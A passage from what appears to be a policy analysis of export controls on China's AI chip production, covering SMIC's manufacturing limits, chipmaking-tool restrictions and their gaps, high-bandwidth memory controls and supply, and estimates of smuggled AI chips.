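BIS can stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips, but it has little direct control over SMIC, which Huawei turned to instead. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan can still withhold the machines SMIC needs. This can matter more than withholding chips, because each machine helps make new chips every month for years.

A ban on chipmaking machines works slowly because factories keep the machines they already have. Epoch AI also assumes that it takes five months to get from starting a wafer to finishing an AI chip.

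### Printing fine lines with DUV light

Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the best DUV machines. Immersion DUV machines narrow the gap a little by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer, but one immersion exposure can't print lines whose centres are much less than about 80 nanometres apart. The finest wires in SMIC's best process are 32.5 nanometres apart.

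SMIC gets from 80 to 32.5 by patterning the same layer several times. The simplest way is to expose the wafer twice, so that the second set of lines falls into the gaps left by the first. The two exposures have to line up almost perfectly. Another method avoids much of the alignment problem:

1. The factory prints lines of a temporary material, for example 128 nanometres apart.
2. It coats them with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines.
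3. It removes the temporary lines. The film from their sides remains as thin walls, 64 nanometres apart.
4. It coats and etches again, using these walls as the new temporary lines, and ends up with lines 32 nanometres apart.

SMIC seems to use exactly these spacings for its transistors' fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current. Ahmad and Wagner worked this out by taking apart Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor that SMIC makes (*Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, 2026).

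This method makes only regular stripes, so the factory needs more exposures to cut them into a circuit. Every extra step takes machine time, and every extra exposure needs another photomask and can misalign the pattern, so the wafer costs more, takes longer to make and has more defects. The finest wires in TSMC's N6 process, which is about as dense as SMIC's best, are about 40 nanometres apart and don't need quadruple patterning.

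Multiple patterning also requires many deposition and etching steps, so a factory without EUV depends more heavily on the tools that perform them. This is one reason to restrict those tools as well as lithography machines.

### How defects limit large chips

A simple formula shows why defects are such a problem for AI chips in particular:

yield = exp(−defect density × die area)

If SMIC's process leaves 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the Ascend 910C's 665-square-millimetre logic dies would yield exp(−0.3 × 6.65), or about 14%, and the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre dies would yield exp(−0.3 × 4), or about 30%. The smaller dies also waste less space at the edge of the round wafer.

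| Defects per cm² | Yield, 665 mm² die | Yield, 400 mm² die | Good dies per wafer, 665 mm² | Good dies per wafer, 400 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 67% | 41 | 96 |
| 0.3 | 14% | 30% | 11 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 14% | 3 | 19 |

Each Huawei Ascend 950 or 910C uses two dies, but the 950's are smaller. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, a wafer therefore yields enough working dies for about 21 950s but only five 910Cs. The drawback is that each 950 has less silicon, 800 square millimetres instead of 1,330. The table also suggests why Nvidia can use very large dies. TSMC's process has few defects, so shrinking the dies would improve yield much less.

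SMIC doesn't publish its defect density, so 0.3 defects per square centimetre is an assumption. It is close to the 0.26 implied by an Epoch AI example in which a 137-square-millimetre phone chip yields 70%. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that SMIC's yields at 7 nanometres are below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. Those figures are hard to interpret without the die size. A 50% yield would be poor for a phone chip, but for the larger 910C die it would imply only about 0.1 defects per square centimetre.

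The formula also underestimates yields, because it treats every defect as fatal. Designers often switch off the faulty part of a large die and sell the rest. This raises yields, but a worse process still hurts large dies the most.

### What SMIC can make

SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, is about half as dense as TSMC's N3P. Ahmad and Wagner measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 108 million for N6, which TSMC introduced in 2020. Without EUV, SMIC has therefore matched the density of a process about five years older.

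Density alone doesn't determine performance. Ahmad and Wagner found that a small, low-power core in an Apple phone chip does 20% more integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core, while using 1 watt instead of 4.5. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's design and part from SMIC's process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found that N+3, which people in the industry sometimes call a 5-nanometre process, is significantly less dense than the leading commercial 5-nanometre nodes.

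SMIC can probably develop two more generations of its manufacturing process. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that the next, N+4, could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, though it would need quadruple patterning on at least one more layer of wiring. The following generation could reach 164 million if SMIC moves the power wiring to the back of the chip, which is a much bigger change. These advances probably wouldn't narrow SMIC's gap with TSMC, which is advancing too.

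SMIC's capacity to make advanced wafers is harder to determine. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that it could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. Nikkei Asia's sources put the figure for all of China much lower, at under 20,000, in an article republished as KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. The sources said China was aiming for 100,000 within one to two years, and one mentioned a target of another 500,000 by 2030. The two estimates may measure different things, such as installed capacity and actual output, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

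The difference matters for judging what limits Huawei's chip output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 910Cs in 2026. That would take about 11,000 wafers a month if SMIC made every die, with 0.3 defects per square centimetre and no packaging losses. This is less than a fifth of SMIC's capacity on Patel and colleagues' estimate, but more than half of China's capacity on Nikkei's.

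This is why Patel and colleagues saw memory, not SMIC, as Huawei's real limit. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. Both could be right, because Huawei gets the most government support when advanced capacity is allocated, according to KrASIA, so a shortage of factory capacity would hurt Cambricon and smaller designers first.

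SMIC's accounts combine old and new processes, so they can't settle this, but they show strong demand. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC was using 93.7% of its capacity and planned to raise prices.

At a 14% yield, SMIC would have needed about 22,000 wafers a month for a year to make the 2.9 million dies, each 665 square millimetres, that leaked from TSMC. That is more than Nikkei's estimate of China's entire advanced output.

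### What each government restricts

The Dutch government acted first. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, it blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Controls on other machines started in October 2022 with the same BIS rule that first restricted AI chips. These were the main steps up to 2025:

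| From | Government | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | EUV machines |
| October 2022 | United States | Some deposition tools for any Chinese buyer; American tools, parts and engineers' help for factories making advanced chips |
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of tool, including some for lithography, etching, deposition and inspection |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Newer immersion DUV machines (NXT:2000i and later) and some deposition tools |
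| November 2023 | United States | Two older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, for advanced factories |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | The same two machines, under Dutch licences |
| December 2024 | United States | 24 more types of tool, plus foreign-made tools for certain listed factories, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | More measuring and inspection tools |

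Some of these rules cover a machine wherever it goes in China, while others depend on what the factory makes. Selling an NXT:2000i to any Chinese buyer requires a licence. An American etching tool that isn't on the control list can go to a factory making simple chips for cars but not to one making advanced logic, which BIS defines as the 16/14-nanometre node or below.

Nearly every system that ASML has launched since 2013 is off limits to China, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *ASML* (2026). But Patel and colleagues say the NXT:1980 can make 7-nanometre logic, and that the rules allow it into China and even into some of SMIC's factories.

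### How much China still buys

Chinese companies legally bought $38 billion of chipmaking tools from the five largest suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to a US House committee investigation reported in ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. China accounted for nearly 39% of the five suppliers' revenue that year, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Lawmakers Say China Bought Nearly $40B in Chipmaking Gear* (2025).

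Much of this equipment makes ordinary chips, which the controls were never meant to stop, so the total is a poor measure of how many AI chips China can make. However, five companies that Washington had restricted over military ties, including SMIC, were among the top 30 customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024, according to The Standard's *US report says European giant others sell to Chinese military linked companies*.

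ASML's machine sales to China rose 109% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, and China's share of its total machine sales rose from 14% to 23%, according to 蕃新聞's *ASML對陸設備銷售暴增109％ 美國加碼出口管制難阻中國半導體擴產* (2026). ASML expects the share to be about 20% for the whole year, well below the 33% of 2025, but it is selling far more machines elsewhere. A fifth of the €44 billion or more that it expects to earn in 2026 is still almost €9 billion.

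### Gaps in the controls

Chinese buyers have often had time to stock up before a rule took effect. Japan's 2023 controls came nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls eleven months after. Patel and colleagues say that such delays are common, that some allied controls never follow, and that Japanese firms have charged extra to rush orders through in the meantime. ASML sold most of its immersion machines to China in 2024, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP.

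IO+ reports that China bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are thought to be running there. HardverFokusz.hu gives the same number of machines but describes them as stockpiled. If many are still in storage, SMIC could keep expanding for some time after a complete ban.

Controls that depend on the factory have a different weakness, because the toolmaker has to know what the factory will make. According to KrASIA's sources, SMIC doesn't describe any of its plants as advanced. SMIC has been on the Entity List since 2020, but the House committee found that BIS's licensing policy for it was permissive and that BIS kept granting licences for tools.

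Huawei has built a network of factories through companies that don't carry its name. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They say the controls don't cover all of these factories. KrASIA reports that another Huawei-backed company, Dongguan Guangmao, was founded in late 2023 and aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nanometres.

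Knowledge is spreading between factories too. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its two latest processes to the foundry Hua Hong because the government told it to. heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* reports that Hua Hong expects to make several thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026. The House committee has called for countrywide bans instead of bans on particular chipmakers. Countrywide bans would be much easier to enforce, but would also cut off Chinese companies that make only ordinary chips and cost the toolmakers far more business.

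Differences between national rules leave further gaps in the controls. Epoch AI notes that one kind of etching tool needs a licence if it comes from the American company Lam Research but not if it comes from Japan's Tokyo Electron. When Patel and colleagues wrote, Japan and the Netherlands also lacked re-export controls matching the American ones, so a restricted tool could reach China through a third country.

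China can also import parts and build the machines itself. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed controls on the main subsystems of chipmaking machines. Patel and colleagues welcomed the idea but pointed out that suppliers in countries without these controls, like VAT Group in Switzerland, could still sell vacuum equipment to China.

Servicing may be the most important gap, because it is the only one whose closure would affect machines already in China. ASML earns an estimated $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year from maintaining machines there, according to IO+. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would end this servicing. Without spare parts and software updates, the machines would probably become less precise and break down more often. Critics reply that Chinese engineers would take some machines apart to repair or copy the rest. They probably would, but factories would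 lose the output of each machine they dismantled, so the ban would still reduce production for a while.

A newer gap in the controls involves equipment for stacking chips. Huawei plans to make up for the low transistor density of SMIC's chips by stacking one layer of logic on another, which it calls LogicFolding. This requires machines that bond two wafers or dies with extreme precision, and Epoch AI found that the controls don't cover most of them. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter.

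Stacking makes the yield problem worse, since one bad die can ruin the whole stack. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of phone dies work, about half of two-layer stacks will work. At the same defect density, about 1% of stacks made from two 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei is starting with phone chips and doesn't plan a stacked version of its Ascend AI chip until 2030, so restricting bonding machines in the next few years could still make a difference.

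### China's own machines

Chinese toolmakers have improved in most areas except lithography, according to Mark Li, a Bernstein Research analyst quoted by KrASIA. Naura introduced its own bonding machine in March 2026. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei set up to copy foreign machines, has raised $2.8 billion, according to Patel and colleagues. JHICC, a former memory maker, lets domestic companies test new tools on a working production line, which helps because factories have long been unwilling to risk their output on unproven equipment.

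In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. Former ASML engineers built it under fake names, using parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip.

The Chinese government wants working chips from the EUV lithography system by 2028, according to StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*. Even people on the project reportedly thought that was unrealistic, according to heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. One obstacle is the mirrors. Those that Zeiss makes for ASML are so smooth that if one were the size of the Earth, its largest bump would be about as big as a toy car. Chinese suppliers can't yet make mirrors that smooth.

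ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV. In October 2026, he said that Chinese lithography companies had made no significant progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). Epoch AI, which doesn't sell lithography machines, also doesn't expect advanced Chinese ones until after 2030.

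ASML's history supports the sceptics. It delivered its first EUV research machines in 2006, but foundries didn't sell chips made with EUV until about 2019. China can go faster because it knows that the method works and has people who have done it before. But even if it needed only half as long, counting from early 2025, it would start making chips with EUV in about 2031, and would then have to build enough machines to make them in significant numbers.

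Fouquet argues against further restrictions on the grounds that Chinese companies have little reason to develop their own machines as long as they can buy ASML's. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, said that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Both have a commercial interest in this argument, but some evidence supports it. The EUV prototype came out of a six-year government programme, which must have started around the time the Dutch government blocked the first EUV sale.

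John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, thinks China will try to replace ASML whatever the West sells it, and will use imported machines to help it do so. China's spending on companies like SiCarrier while it could still buy many foreign tools suggests he is at least partly right. If Fouquet is also right about how far behind Chinese lithography is, a ban on the remaining DUV sales would hold back new factories for years, until Chinese machines could replace ASML's. It would affect SMIC's current output much less, unless it also covered servicing.

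## Restricting high-bandwidth memory

Huawei has to join each logic die from SMIC to enough high-bandwidth memory before the die can run AI models. By late 2025, the memory was harder to get than the dies. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have built 1,175,000 AI chips that year, instead of 805,000, with enough memory for every available logic die. For 2026, they estimated that it could build more than 5 million chips with unlimited memory and about 300,000 without foreign memory supplies.

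Beijing seems to have seen the problem the same way. In the 2025 trade talks it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not to allow more lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Chip prices also suggest that memory is a constraint. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% in 2026 as memory costs held back production, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

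### How HBM is stacked

To make HBM, a manufacturer stacks 8 or 12 dies of DRAM, or ordinary memory, in roughly these steps:

1. It etches deep, narrow holes into each DRAM wafer, at least ten times as deep as they are wide, and fills them with copper.
2. It glues the wafer to a carrier for support, grinds it down from the back to about 50 micrometres, and etches away a little more silicon to expose the copper.
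3. It cuts the wafer into dies, stacks them on a base die that communicates with the processor, and joins the layers with tiny solder bumps.

As with Huawei's stacked logic, one bad layer can ruin the whole stack:

stack yield = (success rate per layer) ^ (number of layers)

CXMT, China's main memory maker, has a yield of only 20% to 30% on HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Reuters' sources. If both figures are for eight-layer stacks and one bad layer ruins a stack, CXMT succeeds with roughly 84% of layers and SK Hynix with 96%. With 12 layers, the same success rates would give yields of about 13% and 59%. This calculation simplifies real production, partly because factories test dies before stacking them, but it shows why CXMT can be fairly good at each step and still throw away most of its output.

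### The December 2024 control

Until the end of 2024, Chinese companies could buy huge volumes of HBM, because the US had concentrated on logic chips, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from a Washington think tank, explains. On 2 December 2024 BIS added HBM to its AI chip controls. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) defines the controlled stacks by this measure:

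memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the stack in square millimetres

Exporting a stack with a memory bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre to the D:5 countries or Macau requires a licence. BIS used density instead of bandwidth so that a designer couldn't avoid the rule by using more, smaller stacks. Ordinary DRAM falls well below the limit, but every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded it. Patel and colleagues describe the control as covering only generations more advanced than HBM2E. BIS's text is broader, which helps explain why Chinese companies rushed to buy HBM2E before the deadline.

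Licence applications for sales to Chinese buyers face a presumption of denial, while foreign companies with plants in China can usually get a licence. The control also covers stacks that SK Hynix and Samsung make in South Korea, because BIS applied its foreign direct product rule to those stacks, according to *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024).

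BIS left an exception for stacks with a density below 3.3. An exporter from the US or a close partner country can send them to a Chinese packaging plant if the packaged chips come back and don't count as restricted AI chips. The exporter has to count the stacks that return and report any unexplained difference of more than 1%.

A more serious gap concerns memory already packaged with a processor. BIS judges the package by its computing power, so good memory could enter China attached to a weak processor. Patel and colleagues allege that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached, presumably so that buyers could remove the memory. They believe this trade stopped in 2025 after they exposed it.

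The same package of rules covered tools for making and packaging HBM, according to Wang's *Export Controls and HBM*. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* reports that BIS also put XMC, a smaller Chinese company developing HBM, under one of its strictest Entity List designations. But BIS left out CXMT, which had expected to be listed and had bought years' worth of tools in 2024. As of September 2025, CXMT was still unlisted and could get leading equipment for etching the vertical holes from Japanese suppliers.

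### What a month's notice cost

The HBM rule took effect on 2 December, but exporters didn't have to comply until 31 December. That month, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, according to Patel and colleagues. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* puts their likely value at over $1 billion. Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks in all, and other sources brought the total to about 13 million.

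Chinese buyers had started stockpiling HBM well before the announcement. In August 2024, Yang, Potkin and Freifeld reported in *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* that Huawei, Baidu and others had been buying more since early that year. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. TrendForce's *Chinese Tech Giants Reportedly Stockpile Samsung's HBM ahead of Potential U.S. Restrictions* (2024) said restrictions were expected as early as the end of August, so buyers had about four more months than they had feared.

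Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight of these stacks, so 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million chips before packaging losses. The 7 million from December alone would make about 700,000 chips if 80% survived packaging, the rate Epoch AI assumes. Those chips would have the rated computing power of 560,000 H100s, not far below Epoch AI's median estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

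Announcing a control long before it takes effect encourages stockpiling, especially of goods like HBM that can be stored for years. BIS knew this, having defended the short notice of its 2022 rules on the same grounds. Exporters do need time to work out which products and customers a new rule covers, but only three companies made nearly all the world's HBM, and BIS could have told them by letter to stop the restricted sales on the day of the announcement. Preventing the purchases made before December would also have required Washington to keep its plans out of the press.

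### Where Huawei gets its memory

Epoch AI reached its figure of 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 by adding up separate estimates for each source of memory:

| Chip | Number | Memory | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | Huawei's reported production target |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | The 2024 stock, less what Huawei has used |
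| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | Forecasts of CXMT's and XMC's output |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | Unusual revenue at two distributors |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. The 34% that use foreign HBM provide about 43% of the total rated computing power, because the 910C is faster than either version of the 950. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so Huawei will have to replace most of that computing power in 2027.

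The 910C figure starts from the 13 million stacks, which hold 16 gigabytes (GB) each, or 208 million GB in total. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of this, or 166 million GB, went to Huawei. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used about 122 million GB, including packaging losses, to make 300,000 of the older 910B and 610,000 of the 910C. The remaining 45 million GB would make another 280,000 of the 910C. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because it thinks Huawei used smuggled HBM in 2025 and saved some of its stock.

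That result depends heavily on Huawei's share of the stock, which outsiders can only guess. If Huawei got 70% instead of 80%, the figure falls from 280,000 to 150,000. If it got 90%, the figure rises to 410,000.

The smuggling estimates are weaker still, and Epoch AI calls them "highly speculative". It treats above-normal revenue at CoAsia and Faraday as sales of smuggled HBM, converts that revenue to memory at $15 per GB, and assigns 80% to Huawei. Reuters' sources say HBM costs several times more through unofficial channels. If the real price was $45, the same revenue would pay for only a third as much memory. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out any HBM smuggled through other companies. About 230,000 of the 1.5 million chips depend on this method, counting the stockpiled memory that smuggled HBM saved.

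The estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high, even though it allows for the five months from wafer to finished chip and counts CXMT's forecast capacity as available only at the end of each year. Together, these assumptions cut the estimate by three quarters. In late October 2026, Reuters reported that CXMT would start limited HBM3E production over the next two months. Memory from wafers started then would mostly go into chips finished in 2027. Huawei could make 240,000 950DTs in 2026 only if CXMT was already producing the older HBM3 in quantity.

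Even the largest number, 750,000 950PRs, is a target rather than a count of finished chips. It comes from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but half of that total comes from Huawei's own reported plans, so the match is weaker evidence for the total than it seems.

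### How scarcity changed Huawei's designs

Huawei designed the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same logic dies and different memory. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes per second (TB/s), half the bandwidth of the older 910C. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has up to 144 GB and delivers 4 TB/s.

Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0, and Tom's Hardware describes it as a kind of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory used in phones. The memory modules in a purported photograph of the chip sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. In early 2026, CXMT was making LPDDR in large volumes but could make very little HBM.

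The two versions suit different stages of running a language model. In the first stage, called prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic each time it reads the model from memory. In the second stage, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and reads the model again for each token.

For example, one user might send a 1,000-token prompt to the 70-billion-parameter model used earlier to compare the H20 and H100, and get a 1,000-token answer. Prefill takes about 0.14 seconds on either a 950PR or a 950DT, because arithmetic is the limit and both chips have the same logic. Generating the answer takes at least 44 seconds on a 950PR but about 18 on a 950DT. Huawei can therefore use the 950PR's plentiful memory for prefill and save its HBM for decode.

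Slower memory now looks more suitable for leading models and large-scale inference than Patel and colleagues had judged. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have placed large orders with Huawei, and the 950PR's price has reportedly risen by about 20%. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips, and V4 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the chip has less data to read from memory. But these buyers had few alternatives, and companies still need HBM to train large models.

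This change of design also shows that the HBM control can't stop Huawei from building chips like the 950PR, because BIS deliberately set the threshold to spare ordinary memory. The control can only make these chips worse than they would be with HBM.

### How fast CXMT can grow

CXMT used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Patel works, expects this to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% to 65% over the same period as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for it.

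Forecasts of CXMT's growth have risen. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to process 490,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2030, counting wafers for all kinds of memory. The newer figures imply about 500,000 a month in 2028.

By some estimates, China's HBM production could grow much faster. Patel and colleagues wrote that China could "easily" make tens of millions of stacks with less than half of its wafer capacity. Twenty million would be enough for 2.5 million 910Cs, before packaging losses. But they forecast only about 2 million stacks for 2026, because CXMT had not installed the tools to convert its ordinary production lines and would need time to improve its yields.

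CXMT has since made progress on HBM3E. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that CXMT was already making small quantities, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says mass production could start in 2027. This roughly matches the forecast by Patel and colleagues that CXMT would probably reach HBM3E in 2026. However, Reuters' sources say its performance in tests was closer to SK Hynix's HBM3, and the low yields will make it expensive.

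Those yields are also the best reason to think CXMT could ramp up production faster. If it raised its yield from 25% to SK Hynix's 70%, it would make 2.8 times as much HBM from the same number of wafers. It could raise its yield partly through experience, which export controls can slow but not prevent.

Epoch AI also modeled a very optimistic case for 2030. It assumed that Chinese companies would process 2 million DRAM wafers a month, above one industry estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make chips equivalent to 12 million to 18 million H100s that year, up from 880,000 in 2026 but still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

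### If smuggling grew tenfold

With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output in 2028 would be equivalent to just under 1 million H100s, or about 1% of Nvidia's. In Epoch AI's model, if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its domestic suppliers provided, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. Output rises elevenfold because memory is the limit on production in this model and Huawei would have eleven times as much of it.

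Epoch AI considers smuggling on this scale implausible. At $15 per GB, the memory would cost more than $40 billion, and it would amount to about 13 times the entire 2024 stockpile. Huawei would also need the logic dies, and at 0.3 defects per square centimetre, SMIC would have to process roughly 84,000 wafers a month to supply them. That is more than Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC's entire advanced capacity in 2027.

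Even so, 11 million H100-equivalents is more than twelve times Huawei's expected output in 2026, so smuggling on this scale would defeat an attempt to slow China down. A much smaller flow of smuggled HBM, equal to what China's factories supply, would still double the number of HBM chips Huawei could make.

### Why the limit shifts to the power of each chip

Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM into two parts: how much usable HBM each company has, and how much computing power it gets from each gigabyte.

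| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per GB | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The memory gap narrows as CXMT converts more wafers and improves its yields. But the gap in chip speed widens, because Nvidia moves to much faster chips made on TSMC's newer processes while Huawei stays with SMIC's. By 2028, an extra gigabyte of HBM would therefore help Huawei much less than it would help Nvidia.

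Huawei could respond by pairing each gigabyte of memory with more logic. But it would then need more wafers from SMIC, and SMIC's wafer supply could become the limit. As China's memory supply grows, the barrier will have to depend more on the controls on chipmaking machines.

The size of this shift is uncertain because it depends on a chip that Nvidia hasn't finished designing. Epoch AI assumes that the Rubin Ultra will have 256 GB of memory in 2028, but reports range from 192 GB to 1 terabyte. With a terabyte and the same speed, Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte would shrink from ninefold to little more than twofold. Nvidia would then make far fewer chips with its HBM, so Huawei would be closer in total computing power and memory would remain the larger part of the gap.

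Measured by total memory bandwidth, which often limits inference, Nvidia's advantage falls from 71 times in 2026 to 32 times in 2028. China's growing HBM supply would therefore help it more in running models than in training them.

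## Detecting and stopping smuggled chips

Smugglers bring finished AI chips into China, as well as the memory Huawei needs to make its own. Chinese developers have good reason to buy the smuggled chips. Only two of the 22 notable AI models built entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware is known were trained on Chinese chips, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

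### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Earlier sections use this median. Epoch AI also estimates that China had obtained roughly 1.2 million more by buying chips legally or making them. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about a third of China's computing power at the median, a fifth at the low end and more than half at the high end. These figures cover only chips physically in China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

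Epoch AI estimated the same flow from both ends: where chips leave the legal trade, and where Chinese buyers get them.

To estimate how many chips leave the legal trade, it listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had reported for 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and nearly 90% of that computing power comes from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. Epoch AI then discounted the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and scaled it up for smuggling that nobody has noticed. A simplified version, with single values in place of Epoch AI's probability ranges, goes like this:

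1. Assume that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the Megaspeed chips reached China, along with all those in the smaller cases. That leaves 191,000 H100-equivalents.
2. Multiply by 80%, Epoch AI's central estimate of how accurate the reports are. That gives 153,000.
3. Divide by the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, which gives about 610,000.

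Epoch AI's full simulation gives an estimate of 530,000. The result depends most on the share of smuggling assumed to have come to light, which Epoch AI put at 25%. If that share were 10%, the estimate would be 1.5 million, and if it were 80%, the estimate would be 190,000. Epoch AI based its figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Those are sensible comparisons, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

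To estimate smuggling from the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold. Reporters can find many of these dealers because selling restricted chips is legal inside China and dealers want customers. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It raised the result by about a fifth to allow for buyers who arrange their own imports, and got a median estimate of about 700,000 chips for the two years.

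The two results are close, but they probably include some of the same chips, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. For example, the Financial Times found dealers offering Supermicro servers in mid-2025, and nobody outside the trade can say how many of those servers came from the alleged Supermicro scheme.

CNAS had earlier estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled two routes: shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and real cloud companies that place large orders and pass part of them on. It also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

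Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended CNAS's work to 2025. The table compares the estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets. The 2024 figure in the middle column comes from CNAS, and the others come from ChinaTalk.

| Period | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
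| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch AI's figures are higher partly because it counts more chips and partly because it thinks the chips were better. It assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Both columns show smuggling tripling in a year, but they aren't independent, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's estimate and Epoch AI used CNAS's assumptions about dealers.

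### Comparing customs records

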